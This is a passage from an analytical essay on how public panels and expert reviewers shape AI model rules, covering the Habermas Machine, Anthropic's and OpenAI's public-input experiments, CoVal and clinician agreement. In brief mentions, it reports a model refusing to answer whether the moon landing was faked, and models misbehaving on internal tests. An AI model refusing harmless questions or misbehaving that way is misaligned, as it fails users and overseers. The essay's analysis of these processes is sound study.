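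Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme through discussion, an effect known as group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in small groups, with the two cities kept separate. Afterwards, most of the Boulder groups were more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups also shrank. A panel of AI enthusiasts might similarly become more extreme in its views on how much freedom to give a model.

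Better designs seem to prevent most of this. Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) examined each small group's opinions on each issue in 21 deliberative polls, 2,601 cases in total. They found no regular or strong tendency for opinions to converge, become more extreme or move towards those of socially advantaged members. Fishkin has an interest in the method's success. The polls also combined mixed groups, balanced materials and moderators, so we can't tell from the result which of these mattered.

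A Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) gives more direct evidence on facilitation. All the groups were like-minded. Some talked freely, and others had a facilitator and rules for discussion. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions, which the facilitated groups largely avoided. Those groups had both a facilitator and rules, so either might be responsible.

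Software now does some of the facilitator's work. In the 2023 forum, Stanford's platform managed the queue of speakers, encouraged people to talk if they hadn't volunteered, and intervened when someone was uncivil. Chang and colleagues did not compare it with a version that lacked these features, so their results don't show how much difference the features made.

### AI that drafts the group's statement

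AI can also write the text that a group agrees on. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
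2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these and criticise the winner. The system then repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

A full round takes about 15 minutes. The system is closer to an election than a conversation because participants never talk to each other and software casts most of the votes. This removes the pressure to conform, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes chances to build trust and empathy.

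In tests, British participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference for the AI's statements was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The paper also cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. The revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, perhaps because people who dislike a statement have more to criticise. The model's predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some people than for others, such as those who write in non-standard English. An inaccurate ranking in effect casts the wrong vote on a participant's behalf. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants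 see and correct their predicted rankings.

It is uncertain whether the method would work for large panels. Tessler and colleagues warn that statements written to win the approval of a thousand people might be short and bland, like those that group-aware consensus favours. They propose dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. This makes each step easier to check, but it could repeat the referendum paradox, in which delegates approve something that most people oppose. If a bare majority decided at every level, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000 could determine the outcome. The danger is smaller with the Habermas Machine because it is designed to find common ground instead of counting majorities, but nobody has yet shown how much of a scattered minority's view would survive three rounds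 of merging.

Language models under-represent minority views when they summarise discussions, according to Zhu and others (2025), whose work is cited by both Enríquez and colleagues and Hafid and colleagues. The Habermas Machine's revised statements over-represented minority views, possibly because the system predicted each participant's vote and gave each of them a chance to object. An organiser who uses AI to summarise a panel can add a similar safeguard by asking every member whether the draft includes their view, and comparing the answers of outvoted members with everyone else's.

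These systems still take up participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people have to keep reading and writing as the discussion develops, and explores having AI agents deliberate on their behalf.

### When a panel should report its division

In the 2023 forum, participants chose how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. After discussion, 39 per cent of the Americans wanted one reminder at registration, 37 per cent wanted periodic reminders and 19 per cent wanted a reminder with every reply. No option had a majority in any of the four countries. Reporting registration as the American panel's choice would mean relying on a gap of about two points among 393 people, which is well within the margin of error. It would be more useful to report that about 95 per cent wanted the chatbot to tell users that it is a bot, but disagreed about how often. The developer could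 then make disclosure a fixed rule and let users choose the frequency.

A panel should report a division when its members understand the question and still disagree about values, since more discussion is then unlikely to settle the matter. It should also report one when the result depends on the counting method, as with the question about the filing cabinet, or when the people most affected by a rule are on the losing side. In that last case, the panel should report more than percentages. If a panel's two blind members lose a 48 to 2 vote on whether a model may describe faces, the developer needs to know that the two are blind and what they would lose.

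Some rules have to be the same for everyone, because one person's choice affects others. For example, developers can't leave it to a user setting whether a model should help campaigns tailor messages to individual voters, since the voters don't control that setting. On rules like this, the panel should vote, publish the count and attach a minority report. The members who lost should write the report themselves, rather than leaving it to the majority or an AI summariser. They should give their reasons and explain which change to the rule would have won their support. Courts also publish dissenting opinions, and later judges sometimes adopt them. Developers revise model norms far more often than most courts overturn precedents, so a good dissent could be useful within a year.

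Reporting a division weakens a panel's influence. A developer that receives a 55–45 result can easily justify choosing either side, but would have to explain rejecting a unanimous recommendation. Members may therefore feel pressure to overstate their agreement. The organiser can reduce this pressure by getting the developer to commit, before the panel meets, to what it will do with a close result.

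## How a panel's view becomes a rule that a model follows

A panel can match the population and argue well but still have no effect on a model, because other people write its questions, edit its answers and decide what to do with them. Two experiments with about 1,000 people each show where a panel's view can get lost. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in unusual detail. In the other experiment, described in *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), people ranked chatbot answers and OpenAI looked for changes to its Model Spec that would fit their rankings.

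### Who took part and what they could talk about

Huang and colleagues hired a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not track race, so the researchers couldn't set a quota for it. An unscreened pilot had produced poor data, so they also asked people whether they had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, and screened out those who were unfamiliar with it. In March 2023, 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so Huang and colleagues expected that the screen would not bias the sample much. But that leaves a large minority whom the screen may have excluded, including many people who, like the tenant, don't use chatbots.

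OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, which probably favours people with more education in countries such as Mexico or Japan.

The questions put to a panel matter as much as who sits on it, because members can't choose an option they aren't offered. Suppose 60 per cent of a panel want a model to write explicit fiction for verified adults only, 25 per cent want a ban and 15 per cent want no restriction. The organiser asks only whether to ban such fiction or allow it for everyone. If three-quarters of the largest group choose the ban, it wins by 70 per cent to 30, even though 75 per cent of the panel want adults to have access.

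Anthropic's participants had a fairly open agenda. Anthropic asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and let them submit their own statements through Polis. The researchers started the list with 21 seed statements, seven based on ideas in Anthropic's own principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. The first participants therefore had to vote on every seed statement before writing their own.

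The project used seed statements because people in pilots without them were often confused and proposed things outside its scope. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds changed the result much, since people eventually voted on 275 statements. They may be right about the voting, but early examples can also influence what people think to write, and the experiment had no second group with different seeds.

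OpenAI chose all the prompts. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), they came from a dozen principles in the Model Spec that could plausibly count as subjective, including those on fairness, empathy, erotica and targeted political manipulation. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four ready-made answers to each, and gave reasons. A participant who cared most about a rule outside that dozen, such as what a model should say about its own nature, had no obvious place to raise it.

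The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that people judge behaviour they can see. Saying which of four answers is best is much easier than foreseeing what the rule "be objective" will do to an answer about vaccines. Anthropic's participants saw no examples of model behaviour, and Huang and colleagues suggest providing some in future.

### From 1,127 statements to 95 ideas

Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant, nonsensical or too garbled to understand. Most of these removals were routine, but some involved decisions about substance. For example, the researchers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with an email account can now do so, but the public constitution doesn't cover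 whether it should.

Editing also changed what some statements meant. The researchers expanded "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which protects only users. The short version could also stop a model from helping a user write harassing messages to a colleague.

Next, the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. To decide how many to keep, they counted the separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, found 95, and worked down the public's ranking until they had 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement reaches that score if 85 per cent of each group agree with it. It fails if more than about 28 per cent of either group disagree or pass, even if the other group agrees unanimously. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the threshold.

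Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off because they expected training to go more smoothly with a document about as long as the existing one. The length of the company's constitution therefore determined how much the public could put into its own. The cut-off was also more precise than the votes could justify. Each statement received about 139 votes, or 70 from each group if the groups were equally large. A score near the threshold then has a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction, so many statements close to the line were included or excluded by chance.

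Three researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count extra just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution does contain repetition, with the word "harmless" appearing six times. Because the training method picks principles at random, repeating an idea gives it more influence on the model. Merging removed this emphasis from the public's version. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all the principles equally, although some probably matter more to people than others.

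Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording hardly alters a principle about respect, but it weakens a prohibition, because when both answers break the rule, the model learns to prefer the one that breaks it less. The researchers also didn't say which principle should win when two conflict, so that was left to the model.

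### Inferring rules from rankings

OpenAI's participants did not review the text of the Model Spec, so the company had to infer their views of it from their rankings. It gave the document to its reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers participants had ranked. The rankings from this "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

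The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that people endorse the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings might match people's whatever document it was applying. Running it again without the Model Spec would help show how much of the agreement comes from the text. The average could also be high even if most people objected to a few important rules.

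OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to participants' choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this, but a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

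Both versions infer a general rule from particular cases, and several rules usually fit the same cases. If people prefer an answer that criticises a senator's tax plan, they may want models to criticise politicians more freely, or they may simply like the detail about tax. OpenAI accepts that the only way to be sure is to ask the participants, but it did not show them the final proposals. In the pilot studies that OpenAI described in February 2025, people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour, so asking participants was feasible.

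### Keeping people's reasons

CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI researchers released in January 2026, preserves more of what the same participants said. For each prompt, they rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. The short version, CoVal-core, has at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for their high ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

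One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context, and another is to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it. CoVal-core has neither, but it does include a criterion recommending simple analogies. A developer who read only the four criteria in CoVal-core would not learn that people disagreed about whether to bring up religion.

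The researchers also use the criteria to score a model's answers. In the full version, an answer gains or loses points for each criterion it meets, according to the formula

points = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10 points, although no other participant saw it. Using average ratings alone would make the second criterion worth twice as much as the first, and multiplying the averages by the full number of raters would make it worth an eighth as much. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that their formula is the best, and they released the raw data partly so others could try alternatives.

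They tested the scores on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. Each person ranked three versions of an answer. People preferred the higher-scoring version in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get half right. The criteria therefore predict a group's preferences fairly well, but one person's only slightly better than chance. This still does not show whether participants would accept the changes to the Model Spec, because they again ranked answers rather than rules.

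OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for research and diagnosis, and note that its criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### The developer's veto

OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed each proposal against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints before it could enter the Model Spec. The company was also less willing to change rules with higher precedence in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence on the hard rules, which users can't change themselves.

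Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same outcomes for three proposals. One was a clarification about political content, which OpenAI adopted. According to OwnYourAI, the old wording allowed "general" persuasive content, while the new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions prohibit exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

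Many participants also wanted models to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused, citing the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but it postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

Of these three proposals, OpenAI refused only the one that contradicted its existing position. The refusal may still have been right, since participants compared single answers and the study did not ask them to consider a campaign that sends a million tailored messages. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation.

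But if participants lacked relevant information, OpenAI could have given it to them and asked again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would. Some might have changed their minds. If most had still wanted tailored messages, OpenAI could no longer have attributed the disagreement to missing information. It would have had to argue that its own judgment should prevail, perhaps because recipients need protection from senders.

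Anthropic used the public constitution only to train a research model, so it didn't have to accept or reject the document as a whole. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an Anthropic policy memo, describes the project as an experiment that leaves room for further versions. About half of the public's ideas already had a counterpart in Anthropic's own constitution, which left dozens for the company to accept or ignore. The model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, says that Anthropic added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. The constitution of January 2026, which staff wrote, has since replaced that list of principles.

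### Whether the trained model obeyed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased than Anthropic's in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They rated the company's model 22 points more harmless on the Elo scale, though one table in the paper labels the same score "harmfulness". A 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, so the difference is small whichever label is correct.

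On questions from US opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public constitution emphasizes impartiality, and asking for an impartial chatbot is different from asking for one that shares your opinions, so the model may have been doing what participants wanted.

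None of these tests measures whether the model follows its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure this. In one of the examples they give, they asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public's model explained why it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples can't show how often the model followed its principles. Sana and colleagues later used the public constitution to test models, but they had trained those models on ratings.

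*SpecEval* (2025) is more systematic. It uses a judge model to assess whether answers adhere to each statement in a developer's published rules. Across 16 models from six companies, Anthropic's were the most adherent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on some important statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. These models are now old. In the main comparison, each company's model also judged its own answers, so a misreading learned in training could go unnoticed. A similar audit of the public's model, with an outside judge, would at least have given Huang and colleagues an estimate of adherence.

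### Earlier and later points of entry

Both experiments asked the public about principles and answers for chatbots that the companies had already decided to build. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify other decisions on which the people affected could have a say:

| Stage | What a panel could help decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build a system for a given purpose, and what it must achieve before release |
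| Data | Which kinds of data to use, in what proportions, and what to exclude |
| Labelling | Which labels annotators use, and how to treat their disagreements |
| Design and objectives | How to balance accuracy against cost, energy use and ease of explanation |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the model learns |
| Release | Whether the finished system meets the agreed requirements |
| Use | Which outside sources the system consults, and which principles guide its answers |

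Authorisation and release may offer a panel more control than fine-tuning does. Suppose a panel sets, before training, the highest rate at which a model may comply with requests for manipulative political messages. Five members propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 50 per cent. Bachmann and colleagues recommend procedures based on the median, which here is 3 per cent. The member who said 50 would gain nothing by saying 100, because the median would stay the same. A developer that has promised to respect the limit can't release a model that exceeds it, whereas a principle such as "be impartial" leaves far more to interpretation. But someone still has to write the test that measures the rate, and a developer can evade the limit by writing an easy one.

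Highly technical stages are harder to open to the public. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion on a model's architecture. They suggest that the public could instead rule out designs with unacceptable consequences, such as very high energy use, and let engineers choose among the rest.

They also say that Anthropic's method of choosing principles came with no formal guarantees. They compare choosing a constitution to electing a committee, with principles as the candidates. Under a proportional rule, a tenth of the participants could fill nine or ten of the 95 places if they agreed with one another, but the consensus threshold guaranteed them no places.

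Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing whether public input has helped by showing people one answer that takes their stated preferences into account and another that ignores them, then asking which they prefer. Huang and colleagues could have done this by showing their 1,002 participants answers from both models without saying which was which. They collected 500 such comparisons for each pair of models, but from paid raters. If the participants had preferred the company's model, something must have gone wrong between their votes and the trained model, even if the trained model did well on bias.

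### Separate answers and a panel's answer

Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted people individually. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements in Polis, while OpenAI's did not see the criteria that others had written. Participants in both experiments never met, discussed a draft or approved a final text. Researchers calculated the collective view afterwards, so no group of participants could object when they narrowed the statement about harassment, and no one could reply on participants' behalf when OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content.

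Consulting people separately is cheap enough to include a thousand of them, which reduces sampling error, and nobody can dominate the others. It works well for finding out which questions divide the public. A panel that answers as a body is better at checking the edited rule, because its members can compare it with what they meant and refuse to endorse it. A developer that wants to say the public supports its rules has a reason to avoid such a refusal.

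A developer could combine the two methods by using a large survey to find the contested rules and then convening a panel of about a hundred people to settle the wording. Editors would show the panel every change of meaning next to the original, and the panel would vote on the final text. If the developer rejected a rule, it would give its reasons in writing, and the panel would meet again to answer them. After training, the same members would compare the new model's answers with the old model's without knowing which was which. This would keep them involved for months, so the organiser would need plenty of alternates.

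## Expert panels

While building parental controls for ChatGPT, OpenAI asked several specialists how best to notify parents when their teenager seems to be in distress. An expert could know the effects of such alerts, such as whether teenagers get help sooner or stop confiding in the chatbot. They could also know the standards of a profession, such as when a therapist may break a young patient's confidence. And they might know what is morally right, including how much a teenager's privacy should count against a parent's wish to be told.

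A child psychiatrist knows more than most people about consequences and professional standards, though that knowledge doesn't transfer perfectly to chatbots. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, point out that clinical guidelines were designed for people who treat a patient over time, not for judging a single piece of machine-generated text. People have argued for much longer about whether the psychiatrist, or anyone else, knows more about the moral question.

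### Whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong

The philosopher C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks. Peter Singer replied in 1972 that moral philosophers should still reach sound conclusions more often than other people, because they are trained to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to collect facts and think.

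One difficulty with relying on moral philosophers is that outsiders have no way to test their judgments, whereas people who couldn't design a bridge can still see whether an engineer's bridges stand. Moral philosophers disagree with one another about most hard cases, and there is some evidence that their training doesn't protect them from ordinary errors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order swayed both groups to a similar degree. Singer's defenders can answer that quick verdicts on artificial dilemmas are a poor measure of what a philosopher could contribute over months of drafting.

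In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who has a doctorate in philosophy and wrote parts of Claude's constitution, argued that philosophers' attempts to turn moral common sense into a system of rules often fail. He also argued that someone who follows the rules can do worse than someone who relies on intuition. Language models already understand moral common sense, so he thinks strict rules can in effect make them dumber. If he is right, a developer needs ethicists less for their theories than to find contradictions and cases that the drafters missed.

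People may not be right to defer even to a reliable moral expert. Alison Hills (2009) argues that a person who accepts a moral verdict on trust doesn't come to understand why it is true, and that this understanding matters in itself. Experts on a panel should therefore give reasons that other people can assess, as well as their conclusions.

Knowing the consequences of a rule also doesn't entitle anyone to choose it. An epidemiologist can predict how many lives a curfew will save, but she can't work out from that how much freedom a life is worth. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls it a fallacy to conclude that someone should be in charge because they know best. People who don't know the consequences may choose a rule that defeats their own aims, but this is a better reason to inform them than to decide for them. A developer's staff have no more right to choose values than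 outside experts do, so experts are a useful check on staff, but that doesn't make the experts representatives of the public.

### Outside experts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside experts, and three groups of them have had some influence on how the companies' models behave.

| Group | What they worked on | Reported effect | Disagreement made public |
|---|---|---|---|
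| Reviewers of Claude's constitution | The document and its revisions | A better document, with no specific changes given | Some reviewers' own later remarks |
| OpenAI's council on well-being | Parental controls and ChatGPT's effects on well-being | Which controls came first, and the tone of alerts to parents | None |
| OpenAI's clinicians | Ideal answers, and more than 1,800 model answers | Fewer undesirable answers | Agreement rates, but not what the disputes were about |

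Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers when Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, and the list now has seventeen. It includes the law scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, the philosopher Will MacAskill, several researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Askell and colleagues say that outside and internal feedback together "improved the document immensely", but they do not say which sentences changed or which suggestions they rejected.

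Some of these reviewers became involved through personal contact. *Is AI Claude christian?* (Taboada Castillo, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah wanted a Catholic view of the company's work and met informally with Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official. Olah also contacted Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former technology executive, according to Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I* (2026). McGuire advised on how to make the model "more discerning".

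Recruiting through contacts tends to bring in people who know each other. McGuire co-founded an institute that links the Markkula Center at Santa Clara University with a Vatican department (Mares, 2026, *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics*). Tighe is that department's secretary, and a third reviewer, Brian Green, works at the Markkula Center. The only two reviewers listed with a religious title are Catholic.

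Anthropic broadened its consultation after publishing the constitution. About 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March 2026, and Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes an April meeting with participants from Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and other traditions. Aleteia (2026) reports that the March summit was closed to the public, though several participants have talked about it. Green found the staff sincere but recalled that people in his session wondered what to do with the information they had gathered. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts that sincerity is the right test and suggests judging companies by their actions and business incentives.

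In at least one case, we can trace the outcome of an expert session. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, who discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Models with the tool misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. The scholars contributed a method for achieving an aim the company already had.

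OpenAI announced its council in October 2025. It then had eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) now lists six and doesn't explain the change. The members mostly study psychology, child development or digital technology. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* points out that the council had no suicide prevention expert, which is a serious gap for a product many people use in a crisis. The company had a wider pool of clinicians to consult, but the council won't discuss a risk unless someone at its meetings raises it.

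### Fewer undesirable answers

That pool is OpenAI's Global Physician Network, nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 of them helped with ChatGPT's responses in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and others gave general advice. OpenAI trained the model using its own guides to good and bad answers, which outside experts reviewed. It also made the Model Spec more explicit on several points, such as not affirming delusions.

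Clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the clinicians' advice. OpenAI's automated tests, which compare two versions of GPT-5, show a much larger change in conversations about psychosis and mania, where compliance with the guides rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Because these tests apply the same guides that OpenAI used in training, they show that the model learned the guides but not that the guides are right.

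### How often clinicians agree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each clinician approves half of all answers, two of them will agree half the time even if they judge at random. A standard correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

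If chance agreement is 50 per cent, the corrected figure is between 0.42 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But if each clinician approves 80 per cent of answers, chance agreement rises to 68 per cent and the corrected figure falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI's report doesn't give the approval rate, so the clinicians' agreement could be respectable or poor.

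Jafari and colleagues found very low agreement among three psychiatrists, who practised with a shared scale for 90 minutes and then rated 360 answers from four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 count as poor under a common guideline. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide, where mistakes are more dangerous, than about answers on attention disorders.

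Answers scored lowest on how well they made clear the limits of what a chatbot can do. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8. Their combined average is about 3.0, which reflects neither standard.

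Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If the new psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three, the average of about 32 psychiatrists' ratings would reach a reliability of 0.75 on this quality, which the guideline counts as excellent. A developer would then have a reliable average, but it might be a compromise that no psychiatrist on the panel supports.

The study probably exaggerates how much psychiatrists disagree in general. It had only three raters, whom the researchers chose partly for their different approaches. Its measure of agreement also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because raters have smaller differences to agree about. Bentley et al. (2026) report much higher agreement, 0.77 after correction for chance, among clinicians who used a scoring guide to rate simulated conversations for safe and unsafe behaviour. Clinicians may well agree on whether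 a chatbot asked about suicidal plans but disagree about how warm it should be. A developer could therefore ask expert panels about specific behaviour wherever possible, and publish the range of opinions where the question is broader.

### Errors that experts share

A panel of experts can be far more accurate than any one member if the experts judge independently and the question has a right answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

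Experts with the same training don't make independent errors. Suppose their shared training helps on four questions out of five, where each expert has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and misleads them on the fifth, where each has only a 30 per cent chance. Each expert is then right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right much less often than it would be if their errors were independent.

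| Experts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A panel gains nothing from having more than about a dozen members. On questions where experts' training misleads them, a single expert is right 30 per cent of the time, a panel of 11 is right 8 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 is almost never right. A unanimous panel may also look more trustworthy than it should. For example, psychiatrists who all trained where crisis lines answer quickly might agree that a model should always give a crisis line's number, and overlook users in countries without one. Members of OpenAI's network have worked in many countries, which should help with such errors.

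### Diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that diversity can matter more than ability. In their computer model, problem-solvers look for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 positions. Each has three step sizes, tries them in order, and moves whenever a step leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, until nobody can improve the result. Ten randomly chosen solvers did better on average than the ten best, because the best solvers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

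The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem accompanying Hong and Page's model has little content and does not support claims about real groups. The model's result also depends on the values being random. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) made the values of neighbouring positions more alike, so a method that worked on one problem tended to work on the next. The best solvers then often beat the random group. This version is probably closer to clinical questions, because medical knowledge carries over from one patient to another.

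Every solver in the model also recognises a better position when another solver finds it. The psychiatrists who disagreed about reminders had no shared standard for what counted as better, so the model barely applies to their dispute. For questions about consequences, a developer could easily test Hong and Page's idea by replacing the tenth psychiatrist on a panel with a school counsellor, an emergency doctor or someone who has lived through a crisis, and recording which risks only the newcomer raised.

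### Reviewers with ties to the developer

A developer that picks its own reviewers can easily end up with people who already think well of it. Green joined other Catholic scholars in a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government over the company's refusal to let its models be used for autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. He may simply agree with those limits, and most people would not call that a conflict of interest. But readers of the constitution can't tell how many candidates Anthropic considered who had a lower opinion of the company.

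Cuéllar, by contrast, now helps choose Anthropic's directors, after reviewing the constitution from outside the company. In January 2026, around the time the constitution came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that he was joining its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Like the other trustees, he has no financial stake in Anthropic.

Some of the people Anthropic chose have criticized its approach. At the Harvard event in September, Weinstock questioned the whole approach of training a model as if it were a child, and worried that it amplifies some of the worst human traits, the Harvard Gazette reports. Rabbi Mois Navon published *Claude's Constitution – A Jewish Ethical Critique* (2026), which he wrote after Anthropic asked him for feedback. Readers learned of these criticisms only because both men chose to make them public. Developers could let professional bodies nominate some of the reviewers, and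 could publish each reviewer's main objection with a reply.

### Experts and the public on the same question

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions about AI to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through conference programmes. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Experts' knowledge of the technology doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting what it will do to jobs or friendships, and many of them earn their living from it. Just over half of each group, however, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

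Experts and the public were both divided over reminders that a chatbot is not human. The American participants in Meta's 2023 forum disagreed about how often a chatbot should give one, and some wanted it with every reply, much like the strict psychiatrist. The settings differed, since the forum discussed chatbots in general and the psychiatrists rated answers to people in distress. But if knowledge could settle the matter, the psychiatrists should have agreed more than the public did, and there is no sign that they did. Jafari and colleagues cite similar earlier work by Gordon and others, in which expert labels often added new disagreements instead of resolving those among ordinary raters.

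### Public aims and expert means

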